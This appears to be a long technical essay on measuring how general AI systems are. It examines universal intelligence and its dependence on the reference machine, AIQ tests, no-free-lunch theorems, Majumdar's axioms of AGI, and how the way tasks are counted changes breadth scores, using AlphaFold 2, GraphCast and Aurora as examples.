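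The wrapped AlphaFold 2 from the previous section, which gives a fixed response to anything but sequences, is a computable policy once its random seed is fixed. Its dogmatic environment would run a copy of AlphaFold 2 and compare every action with the copy's. A more accurate protein model would get zero reward forever once it placed an atom differently. On a reference machine that favours this environment, AlphaFold 2 has nearly the highest universal intelligence possible. The same construction works for GraphCast or for a program that does nothing. AlphaFold 2's score may still be low, because the prior works by lowering other agents' scores to AlphaFold 2's level.

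*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. By that standard, Υ does not rank agents. Leike and Hutter also show that no agent can match another in every environment and beat it in some. If two agents act differently at some point, there is an environment that leads them to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's choice and 0 for the second's. A prior that gives this environment nearly all the weight ranks the first agent higher, and another prior ranks the second higher.

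### Can natural machines rescue the measure?

The obvious reply is that these machines are contrived, and that a sensible tester would use a natural one. One way to make this precise is to ask how long an interpreter the rigged machine needs on an ordinary machine U. Leike and Hutter give an upper bound for the dogmatic prior:

K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant

The term K(π) is the complexity of the favoured policy. GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters occupy about 1.2 billion bits at 32 bits each, so making a machine dogmatic about GraphCast in this way more or less means building GraphCast into it. The same is true of AlphaFold 2. A limit on the interpreter's length would rule out such machines.

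This reply is partly persuasive, but it offers less protection than it seems to. A program that does nothing has a very small K(π), so a limit strict enough to exclude the specialists would still allow machines on which doing nothing is almost optimal.

A machine can also favour a specialist without containing it. In Leike and Hutter's version the agent acts before it observes anything, so the wrapped AlphaFold 2 has no sequence yet and must begin with its fixed response. An environment could give a reward of 1 forever to any agent that begins this way and 0 to the rest. Giving this environment a weight of 1 − ε might add a hundred bits to the interpreter, and AlphaFold 2 would then score at least 1 − ε. Every other agent with the same opening would too, so the score would not measure ability with proteins. But AlphaFold 2 would rank above any learner that opened differently. A limit strict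 enough to exclude this machine would probably also exclude most pairs of real programming languages.

Leike and Hutter themselves answer that the requirement only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the machine on which to measure the interpreters.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, had tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by comparing how easily machines could imitate each other. His example starts with an ordinary computer and a string of a million coin tosses. A second computer prints this string when given the one-bit program 0. When given a program that begins with 1, the second computer drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer needs one extra bit to imitate the first, but the first needs about a million to imitate the second. Müller hoped that unnatural computers would be hard to imitate in general.

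He therefore imagined a random walk among computers, in which a universal computer receives random bits and each bit can make it imitate a different computer from then on. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each computer would be a natural weight for that computer, with no need to pick a reference machine.

Müller proved that no stable pattern exists for the set of all computers. There is an endless chain of computers in which each one imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can continue along the chain forever without returning. The walk settles on some smaller sets of computers, but someone must choose the set. Relabelling all the outputs of a suitable set by any computable rule gives another set that works equally well.

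He concluded that every attempt of this kind must fail, because there is always more than one way to encode an object as a string. For example, a file describing a gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. He argued for this conclusion but did not prove it for all possible methods. Restricting the choice to simple encodings would again require a reference machine, to define "simple". *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes more narrowly from later work that if some class of machines is especially good for induction, that class can't allow arbitrary weights.

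In the newest proposal, *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) gives up on neutrality and uses a language model as the reference machine, so that whatever is easy to say in ordinary human language counts as simple. His test asks for the continuation of a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The program is a hint in English, here "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to those words after seeing the sequence. The difficulty of the item is this length plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to work out the answer. This sum follows Leonid Levin's computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which also counts running time.

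Hernández-Orallo generated 151 sequences and gave them to twelve language models. With the small model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 items passed all his checks, and their difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the models' success. He repeated the analysis with two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, as the reference machine. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Fable 5.1 with both Qwen models. With Qwen3-14B, Sol's success rate fell to two thirds at 129 bits of difficulty and Fable's at 116; with Qwen3-8B, the figures were 194 and 167. With Phi-4, Fable was ahead, at 130 bits to Sol's 125. That gap is small, and part of the change may have occurred because the items that passed the checks differed somewhat between machines. The two weakest models were at the bottom with all three machines.

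So the large differences between systems seem to hold across reasonable reference machines, while the small ones vary, at least when all the systems work with text. This is more consistent than Leike and Hutter's theorems might suggest, but it depends on using machines that reflect the same culture, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a bias toward English and Western culture.

### Sampling random programs

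Shane Legg and Joel Veness took a more direct approach in 2011. They picked one simple machine and tested real agents on it. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, avoids calculating K by generating programs at random, bit by bit. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so simple environments automatically appear more often. The estimate of Υ is the agent's average reward over N sampled programs:

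AIQ(π) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

The programs are written in BF, a language with only eight symbols. In each turn, the test puts the agent's action on an input tape, runs the program, and reads a reward and an observation from the output. It discards programs that exceed 1,000 computing steps in a turn. The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of its rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

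Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples per test for all agents except the slowest, MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as the two had expected. From worst to best, they were random play, an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation), and MC-AIXI. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order.

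This shows that one can run an approximation of Υ and get sensible results for simple learners. It is weaker evidence about the choice of machine. The ranking held when Legg and Veness changed the number of tape symbols and swapped the order of reward and observation, but the machines they tested were all variants of BF. They say they have only one data point, though they find it encouraging that BF was the first machine they tried.

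Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments. His results matched the original ones for the simpler agents but not for MC-AIXI. Unlike Legg and Veness, he found that the number of available actions made some difference. He considers the test reliable but sensitive to its settings, and suspects that its environments are not complex enough.

A later experiment fits that suspicion. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two methods from deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum AIQ as classical Q-learning, and large differences appeared only when training was short. The table used by classical Q-learning works well in a tiny environment, so a test made of tiny environments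 gives a neural network little chance to do better. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network.

Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, give two reasons why random sampling won't scale: it rarely produces a complex environment, and the programs it does produce need not resemble any real problem. (Their own measure has the same initials but works differently. It places existing tests in a space according to their complexity and how much they differ.)

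### The anytime test and the comparison with humans

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test for any machine, human or animal, at any level of intelligence and any speed. The examiner could stop it at any time and still have a score, and a longer test would give a more precise one. Their "anytime" test moves to harder environments when the examinee does well, so complex environments matter more than they do in Υ. They also exclude environments in which an early mistake is fatal or the agent's actions make no difference.

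The anYnt project, based in Valencia, built simplified versions of the test. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011), the examinee moves between cells connected by a random network of paths. Two characters, called Good and Evil, move through the same cells in a repeating pattern. Good leaves rewards and Evil leaves penalties. The examinee isn't told which is which, and does best by working out the pattern and staying close to Good.

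Twenty people from a university department, aged 20 to 50, each took a test of seven environments, which had three to nine cells each and 350 steps in total. Q-learning took the same twenty tests. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Nobody on the project concluded from this that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. The comparison favoured the program in some ways. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its two main settings and kept the best, and the people could not wipe their memory between environments as the program did. The sample was also small. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think the main fault is how the test chooses its environments, which favours simple patterns and leaves no room for rich interaction, social skills or building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness suspect that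 the random patterns suited an algorithm better than a human.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps in each of several hundred environments. Q-learning's score fell as the environments became more complex, while an agent that could foresee Good's next move scored about the same in all of them. So the test can grade environments by their difficulty for a learner, but it fails on the comparison with people, even though that is about as clear a case as a measure of generality could have.

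### What a protein or weather model would need

The wrapped AlphaFold 2's AIQ score can be worked out without running the test. Legg and Veness ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, which ignore their rewards, both get 0. They also get 0 in Alexander and Hutter's version of Υ. AIQ would also hardly ever include a protein environment. If such an environment takes 1,000 bits, the chance that one appears among 10,000 samples is about 10⁻²⁹⁷.

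To make the specialists' skills count, someone would have to replace BF with a machine on which short programs can describe proteins and weather. Legg and Veness, who considered this option, suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge appears about as often as it does in life, but they note that such a machine is much harder to build. It might include physics simulators that random programs could call, and whoever chose the simulators would largely decide how the specialists rank.

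The test would also need much more computing. A BF program gets 1,000 steps per turn, too few to output the roughly 450 million numbers in GraphCast's input. Running 10,000 environments for 100,000 steps each would take a billion forecasts, or about 32 years on one computer if each forecast took a second. Testing the training pipelines would take far longer, since each environment would require a new training run.

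A narrower test is feasible now. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let an examiner restrict the class of environments to measure a specialised ability. An examiner could sample protein environments with different organisms and scoring rules, and AlphaFold 2 would probably do well. The test would measure its capability with proteins and how far this extends within the field, but not whether it can do anything else.

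*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls Υ practically uncomputable and replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum of scores on a finite list of tasks.

Anyone with the list can calculate this for AlphaFold 2 or Aurora, but they must choose the tasks and weights themselves. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid that choice by using Kolmogorov complexity.

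## No-free-lunch theorems and whether generality is relative to a task distribution

If people can't agree on how to weight tasks, one option is to give every possible task the same weight. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, under their conditions, every learning algorithm then has the same average score as random guessing. Some researchers conclude that no system can be truly general and that specialists such as AlphaFold 2 will keep outperforming general systems. The theorems are correct, but this conclusion also depends on other premises that have much less support.

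### A case with three inputs

Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each with a label of 0 or 1. A predictor sees that A has the label 1 and must guess the labels of B and C, which can be labelled in four ways. The table shows how many labels three predictors guess correctly in each case.

| True labels of B and C | Guesses 1, 1 | Guesses 0, 0 | Guesses 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
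| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Over the four cases, each predictor gets four of its eight guesses right, and so does one that guesses 0, 1. Guessing 1, 1 therefore does no better than guessing 0, 0, even though continuing the pattern may seem sensible.

David Wolpert proved a general version of the no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that if every function from inputs to labels is equally probable, any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside their training data. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give this error as (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of possible labels. Under this assumption, someone predicting the next amino acid in a protein, with 20 options, would be wrong 95% of the time whatever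 method they used. The labels already seen carry no information about the others, so even after a million examples, every label is still equally likely for a new input.

The theorem counts only unseen inputs, since otherwise an algorithm that memorised its training data would beat one that ignored it. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) points out that the theorem also depends on how the tester scores mistakes. Suppose the labels are temperatures of 0, 1 or 2 degrees and the penalty is the square of the error, a common choice in weather forecasting. If the three temperatures are equally likely and follow no pattern, a forecaster who always says 1 has an average penalty of 2/3, while one who always says 0 has an average of 5/3. The first forecaster does better only because guessing the middle value avoids the largest errors.

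Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the result to search, in which an algorithm looks for the best of many candidates, such as the shortest route through a set of cities. For any two search algorithms a and b and any number of steps m,

Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, b), summed over all functions f

where y₁ to yₘ are the values that the algorithm finds in its first m checks. The theorem assumes a finite number of candidates and values, an algorithm that never checks the same candidate twice, and a score that depends only on the values found. With the three inputs above, any algorithm that looks for a label of 1 and may check two inputs succeeds for six of the eight possible labellings. In one of Wolpert's examples, an algorithm that looks for low points by going uphill does as well, over all functions, as one that goes downhill.

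Predictors with equal averages can still succeed on different problems. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this with a general-purpose classifier and a specialised one that have the same average performance. The three inputs give a similar example if the predictor sees the label of one input, picked at random, and guesses the labels of the other two. A predictor that always guesses the label it saw is right every time for two of the eight labellings (all 0s and all 1s) and a third of the time for the other six. A predictor that always guesses the opposite is never right for those two and right two thirds of the time for the other six. Both average one half, but the second beats chance on six labellings and the first on only two. If we measured generality by counting those labellings, the second would look more general, which is a reason to doubt that all labellings should count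 equally.

### Sets that are closed under permutation

The no-free-lunch theorem for search also holds for some sets that don't include every possible function. In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that, when the functions in a set are weighted equally, all search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if a function is in the set, so is every function made by rearranging its values among the inputs.

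For example, the three labellings with a single 1 (100, 010 and 001) form a set closed under rearrangement, and every algorithm needs two checks on average to find the 1. If we remove 001, an algorithm that checks A and then B needs 1.5 checks on average, while one that checks C, then A, then B needs 2.5. Algorithms can also tie when functions have unequal weights, as long as all rearrangements of a function have the same weight. A tie between predictors requires a stronger symmetry, because in the set with a single 1, a predictor that sees a 1 at A can work out that B and C are both 0.

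Real domains lack this symmetry. Shuffling the temperatures on a weather map among its grid points would almost never produce a possible state of the atmosphere, because neighbouring points usually have similar temperatures. Related proteins also tend to have similar shapes, and AlphaFold 2 relies on this when it uses an alignment of related protein sequences. Shuffling the shapes among the sequences would destroy this pattern.

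### The same result for agents

Universal intelligence, Υ, scores agents that act and receive rewards. The original no-free-lunch theorems don't cover such agents, but Hibbard (2008) proved a version that does in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. Each environment is a finite-state machine in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard assumed that all machines with the same number of states count equally and that no machine returns to an earlier state. Under these assumptions, every agent's score equals the average of the possible rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1, the wrapped AlphaFold 2 and the simple table learner both score 0.5.

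The proof pairs machines that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it never returns there to use what it has learned. So at every step, each possible reward is equally common across the machines.

The no-free-lunch result depends on the ban on returning to a state. Consider the four machines that have a single state and two actions, with a fixed reward of 0 or 1 for each action. An agent that always takes the same action gets the reward in two of the four. An agent that switches actions after a 0 and otherwise repeats its last action gets the reward in three, after at most one mistake. So learning can help even when all environments count equally, provided that the agent can return to a state.

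Hibbard argues that the ban is realistic because, by the second law of thermodynamics, the physical universe never returns to exactly the same state. People still predict things by noticing that a situation resembles an earlier one. In a shorter version for a 2009 conference, Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. The complexity weights in Υ do this, but Hibbard prefers to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world.

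### The argument that no system is general

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv draw a practical conclusion from the theorems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, from February 2026. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. No single learning algorithm works best for every problem.
2. A truly general system would have to do well at anything computable. This isn't feasible, because a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each.
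3. A definition that covers only some tasks, such as those humans can do, is not a definition of generality.
4. A system that concentrates on one task will usually outperform a system that divides its resources among many.

They conclude that the field should stop aiming for generality and build specialists that adapt quickly. Their main example is AlphaFold, which set a new standard of accuracy because its developers chose the data and architecture for one scientific task. They expect that an AI asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would not match a specialist at predicting protein structures, unless it contained something like a specialist.

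LeCun had already argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis called the brain general because, like a Turing machine, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They write that even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

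They are right about the fraction. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to label every string of 20 bits with a 0 or a 1, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these labellings have no description much shorter than the full list of about a million labels. No person or machine could learn one of them from a small sample, so this failure doesn't make humans narrow compared with anything else. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because a laptop with unlimited memory can also compute anything computable. Neither standard helps to compare a person with AlphaFold 2, or AlphaFold 2 with Claude Fable 5.2.

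### Equal weights assume that nothing can be learned

The first premise is true but has little bearing on real problems. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If all sequences of colours are equally probable, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an older criticism that learning is by definition impossible in such a universe, so it's not surprising that all learning algorithms are equally good there.

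Even a small change to the weights breaks the tie. Suppose the case in the table where B and C are both 1 has a weight of 0.4 and each of the others has 0.2. The predictor that guesses 1, 1 is then right 60% of the time on average, and the one that guesses 0, 0 is right 40% of the time.

Wolpert uses the uniform average over all functions as a tool, without claiming that all functions are equally probable in the real world. He uses it to show that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is making an assumption about which problems will come up. Saying that the real distribution is uneven doesn't justify the preference, since it could be uneven in favour of the other algorithm. His example is cross-validation, a standard method that holds back part of the data and picks the algorithm that best predicts the held-back part. Picking the algorithm that predicts it worst does equally well when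 averaged over all functions. The algorithms also tie if we average over all possible distributions instead of all functions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this last step only moves the problem, because Wolpert must now justify weighting all distributions equally before anyone else has to defend an alternative. This is a fair reply to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. It doesn't affect Wolpert's more modest point that a preference between algorithms depends on an assumption, which is the important point for a measure of generality.

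The assumption can be quite weak. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) maintains that general learning requires only that the environment has some structure, without specifying which kind. Lattimore and Hutter try to prove something like this. They first show that if simpler functions are more probable, in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, some algorithm does better than chance, although they call this result extremely weak. They then study an algorithm that always picks the simplest function that fits the training data. If it sees a small share θ of n inputs, its error on the rest is at most roughly

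2K / (nθ)

where K is the complexity of the true function in bits. For a function of 1,000 bits on a million inputs, with a tenth of the labels seen, this comes to about 2%.

No computer can run the algorithm, because it needs exact complexities. It also needs training inputs that are well spread, for instance by random selection. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the label of a four-bit string is its first bit, and the training data contain only the eight strings that begin with 0. The algorithm will probably predict 0 for every string and mislabel the other eight. The Protein Data Bank is not a random sample either, since some proteins are much easier to study in the laboratory than others.

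Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data have the kind of structure that such results require. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in various datasets. If a network gives a label probability p, encoding that label takes about −log₂ p bits. If it gives each of 10,000 correct binary labels a probability of 0.9, they take about 1,520 bits instead of 10,000, plus the bits needed to describe the network. Random labels would almost never compress this much. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard image datasets, the labels and network together took far fewer bits than listing the labels directly.

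They also rearranged tables about subjects such as online advertising and flight delays into small images and used them to train networks designed for photographs. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the networks learned to predict the labels, and the researchers could prove limits on their error for new cases. They conclude that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns and that data from very different fields tend to have such patterns, so one type of model can work across many fields. People had thought these datasets worth collecting, which probably makes them easier to learn than arbitrary problems, but they also represent the kinds of problems people want AI to solve.

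### From learning algorithms to trained models

The theorems compare learning algorithms, which take in data and produce a predictor. The frozen AlphaFold 2 is a predictor, already trained on data from this world. In the theorems' terms, protein folding is a single function, which assigns each sequence its actual shape, and weather forecasting is another. A system that does both has to get two functions right, not all possible ones. The theorems don't limit how well a system can do on two or even ten thousand functions.

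Two functions conflict only when they give different labels to the same input. For example, no predictor can label inputs B and C correctly both when their labels are 1, 1 and when they are 0, 0. Amino-acid sequences and weather maps are easy to tell apart, so a program that sends sequences to AlphaFold 2 and weather maps to GraphCast performs as well as each of them in its own field. When two tasks share an input, such as a paragraph that one user wants translated and another wants summarised, adding an instruction to the input removes the conflict.

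Sterkenburg and Grünwald find a similar gap in the case against general learning algorithms. The theorems assume that an algorithm receives only data. Many standard algorithms also receive a model, which is a set of hypotheses or starting probabilities that expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. The same procedure can then work in many fields if the user changes the assumptions to suit each one. Every algorithm that uses only data fails on some problem where another algorithm succeeds, but this doesn't rule out a general procedure that takes its assumptions from the user. By the same reasoning, a language model that receives a description of the task has more information than the examples alone provide.

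They also cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot about algorithms that predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s. For several definitions of success, every algorithm has another that succeeds on all the same sequences and on others too. So no algorithm is best, but some are more general than others in a clear sense. Leike and Hutter, by contrast, showed that no agent can match another in every environment and beat it in some. The results are compatible because Leike and Hutter compare exact scores, while Belot considers only whether an algorithm succeeds.

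### Whether specialists win

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to specialist algorithms as well as general ones, so they don't imply that specialists perform better. Averaged over all functions, the procedure that produced AlphaFold 2 is no better than guessing, and it does well on proteins because it suits them. Wolpert expresses an algorithm's expected performance as a sum over all functions, in which the probability of each function is multiplied by the algorithm's performance on it. An algorithm therefore does well if it performs best on the likely functions, whether there is one of them or thousands.

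The argument about energy is separate from the theorems and more relevant to real systems, which have limited resources. But it assumes that a system divides its energy evenly and that what it learns for one task doesn't help with another. Suppose ten tasks each require 10 units of knowledge, 8 of which are common to all ten. Ten specialists would need 100 units in total, while one system for all ten would need 28. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but note that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same parameters.

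With the same budget, the best possible protein specialist is at least as good at proteins as the best possible system for both proteins and laundry, because a team that cares only about proteins could build the second system too. The two may tie, however, and real systems rarely have the same budget.

On current evidence, whether a specialist beats a more general system depends on the task and on the resources behind each system. AlphaFold 3 is still better than Claude Fable 5.2 at predicting how unfamiliar proteins fold, but Fable 5.2 beat the specialists in Tu's test. Aurora, which was trained more broadly than GraphCast, mostly beat it, but Aurora is also about 35 times as large, so its broader training may not be the reason.

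A system can also be general without succeeding at everything, contrary to the third premise. A general hospital doesn't treat every disease, but it is more general than an eye clinic. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about a word, and reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. That may be a good reason to avoid the term "AGI" as a goal, but we can still compare how general two systems are. Their alternative measures how fast a system adapts, but it covers only tasks that have "utility". They leave open how to define utility, so they too need a way to decide which tasks count.

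### Majumdar's axioms

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this dependence part of the definition. Nine axioms, including breadth, transfer, robustness and tool use, define AGI relative to a set of tasks, a distribution μ over them, a performance measure and a budget of resources. The breadth axiom requires

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ for a task drawn from μ

where θ is the passing score and δ is the share of failures allowed. Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI with no stated distribution is undefined, not false.

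The definition is useful, but several theorems built on it are weaker than Majumdar's summary implies. To show that generality depends on μ, the proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. According to the proof, suitable thresholds make all the axioms hold in the first case and fail in the second. This works for breadth, but the transfer axiom requires earlier experience to improve performance, and a high score doesn't guarantee that. The example is also extreme, because AlphaFold 2 can pass the breadth axiom when the distribution contains only one task.

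Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality. The proof mixes in a task the agent fails, but that task's share must exceed δ. If the axiom allows 5% failures and the agent fails 1%, the new task must make up about 4% of the mixture before the agent stops qualifying as general. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the failure limit. The theorem against universal robustness has a similar fault, because its proof works only if the axiom allows no failures.

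According to a theorem about transfer, an agent's average score on n practice tasks differs from its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution by at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much the trained agent depends on the particular practice tasks. When I is small, this difference is small and practice scores are reliable, although Majumdar infers that they are unreliable.

Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it satisfies the axioms. The theorem is about programs with no limit on their running time. If a budget limits the running time and there are finitely many tasks, a tester can run the agent on all of them. If there are too many tasks to run, the tester can use a sample. If the tester draws 1,000 tasks independently from μ and scores each from 0 to 1, the average is within about 0.04 of the true value with 95%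 confidence. A tester can therefore estimate whether an agent is general relative to a known distribution, provided that the tester can draw tasks from it.

### Choosing a task distribution

One of Majumdar's simpler results is correct and helps explain why the distribution matters. The highest score we can guarantee under every distribution over a finite set of tasks is the system's score on its worst task. This guaranteed score would be 0 for AlphaFold 2 if the set included chess, and for almost any system if the set included a task it couldn't do.

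A system's generality is therefore relative to a task distribution, but some distributions are better than others. A uniform distribution over all functions is a poor choice because past observations then carry no information about future ones, so no system does better than guessing on average. Weighting tasks by complexity avoids this problem, although the weights depend on the reference machine. Weights based on the work people do, as in the hospital example, are less universal, but anyone can check them against records.

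Some comparisons hold whatever the weights are. For instance, the program that scores 60 on every task always has a higher average than the all-rounder that scores 30. Majumdar's breadth axiom allows a similar comparison of specialists. Suppose the passing score is one all three specialists reach in their own fields, and the axiom allows 5% failures. AlphaFold 2 then passes only if almost all the weight is on predicting protein structures, and GraphCast only if almost all of it is on weather. Neither system passes on every distribution where the other does, so neither is more general.

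Aurora, counted with its fine-tuned versions, passes on every task distribution where GraphCast passes, at least for the weather variables that both models forecast. It also passes on distributions that put much of their weight on air pollution or ocean waves. Aurora is therefore more general than GraphCast in a sense that doesn't require choosing a single distribution. This advantage disappears if "Aurora" means only the version fine-tuned for weather.

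## Breadth of task coverage and the problem of counting tasks

Most people who call a system general mean that it can do many different things. To turn this into a measure, a tester can list some tasks, set a passing score and see how many of the tasks the system passes. The result is the system's breadth:

B = Σ wₜ · [sₜ ≥ θ], summed over all tasks t on the list

where sₜ is the system's score on task t, wₜ is the weight of that task and θ is the passing score. The bracket equals 1 if the system passes and 0 if it fails. If every weight is 1, B is the number of tasks passed, and if the weights add up to 1, it is a weighted share.

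Requiring a passing score excludes tasks that a system can't attempt at all. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, point out that a rock isn't an extremely poor tennis player, because it doesn't play tennis. In the same way, AlphaFold 2 isn't a bad chess player. The difficulty with B is choosing the list of tasks, because the same abilities can be counted as one task or thousands.

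### Merging and splitting

Any list of tasks can become a single task. Suppose the tasks are D₁ to Dₙ, each a set of inputs x with correct outputs y. Attach the number of the task to each input and put everything together:

D = { ((i, x), y) : (x, y) is in Dᵢ }

A set of inputs with a rule for scoring outputs is a task. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) uses this construction to combine datasets, much as a school exam combines questions from several subjects.

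Splitting a task is just as easy, because each group of its inputs, scored by the same rule, is a task of its own. A system that succeeds on every input therefore passes one task or as many tasks as there are inputs, depending on how the list of tasks divides them.

Dividing a task's weight among its parts solves only part of the problem. If each new task gets a share of the old weight in proportion to its inputs, splitting leaves the average score unchanged but can still change B. Suppose the passing score is 80 and a system averages 70 on translation, which has a weight of 0.2. The system fails, so translation adds nothing to B. If half the inputs are French and half Finnish, and the system scores 100 on French and 40 on Finnish, splitting the task by language lets it pass French and adds 0.1 to B. Merging tasks can also raise B. A system that scores 100 on one task and 70 on another of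 equal size passes only the first, but it averages 85 on the merged task and passes it.

A tester could keep splitting tasks until each input is its own task and no further splitting is possible. B is then the weighted share of inputs on which the system passes. Instead of deciding how to count tasks, the tester must now choose a task distribution by weighting every input, which means deciding how many proteins count as much as one weather map.

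It is hard to say what would make any of these divisions artificial. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed the difficulty in the 1950s with the word "grue", which he invented for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about later emeralds. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

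The number of tasks a system passes depends on how the same inputs are divided into tasks. Suppose a list contains structure prediction and weather forecasting, with requests for each spread evenly over the day. AlphaFold 2 passes one of the two tasks. Now divide the same requests differently, so that task P is structure prediction before noon and weather forecasting after noon, and task Q is the reverse. AlphaFold 2 succeeds on only half of the requests in each task, so with a passing score of 80% it passes neither. P and Q seem contrived to someone who starts from structure prediction and weather forecasting, but structure prediction would seem just as contrived to someone who starts from P and Q, because they would have to define it as P before noon and Q after noon.

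Goodman answered that we should prefer words that have been used successfully in past predictions. Testers do something similar when they use familiar names for tasks, as does EU law with the term "distinct tasks". This usually works well enough, but familiar names reflect what people have needed to talk about.

### GraphCast's 1,380 targets

GraphCast's results against the conventional forecast HRES show how much the division into tasks can matter. GraphCast predicts 227 numbers for each point, of which Lam and colleagues compared 69: five variables at 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus four at the surface. They left out rainfall because its reference data have known biases. They compared each number at 20 lead times, from 12 hours to 10 days, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the lower error on 1,246 of these targets (90.3%), and the difference was statistically significant on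 89.9% of all targets.

GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9% of the 1,280 targets left after excluding the top level (50 hectopascals, about 20 km up). It was significantly better on 99.7% of the 1,180 targets left after also excluding the next level. These percentages imply that it was significantly better on at most six of the 100 targets at the top level.

One could also count the nine variables as nine tasks and calculate the result from the published percentages alone. That result depends on what counts as passing a variable.

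| Division of the same forecasts | Tasks passed | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| By variable, level and lead time | 1,246 of 1,380 | 90% |
| By variable, passing if GraphCast wins most targets | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| By variable, passing only if it wins every target | at most 4 of 9 | at most 44% |

The last figure is low because each of the five atmospheric variables includes the top level, where GraphCast almost always lost. All the rows in the table describe the same set of forecasts, and a tester could justify using any row.

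Forecasting can also be divided into tasks in other ways. When Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model, they used the 252 targets that Pangu-Weather's developers had reported, and GraphCast did better on 99.2% of them. Dividing by place and season would reveal different weaknesses. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) reports a seasonal weakness in the south of the country and suggests adapting the model to winter conditions there.

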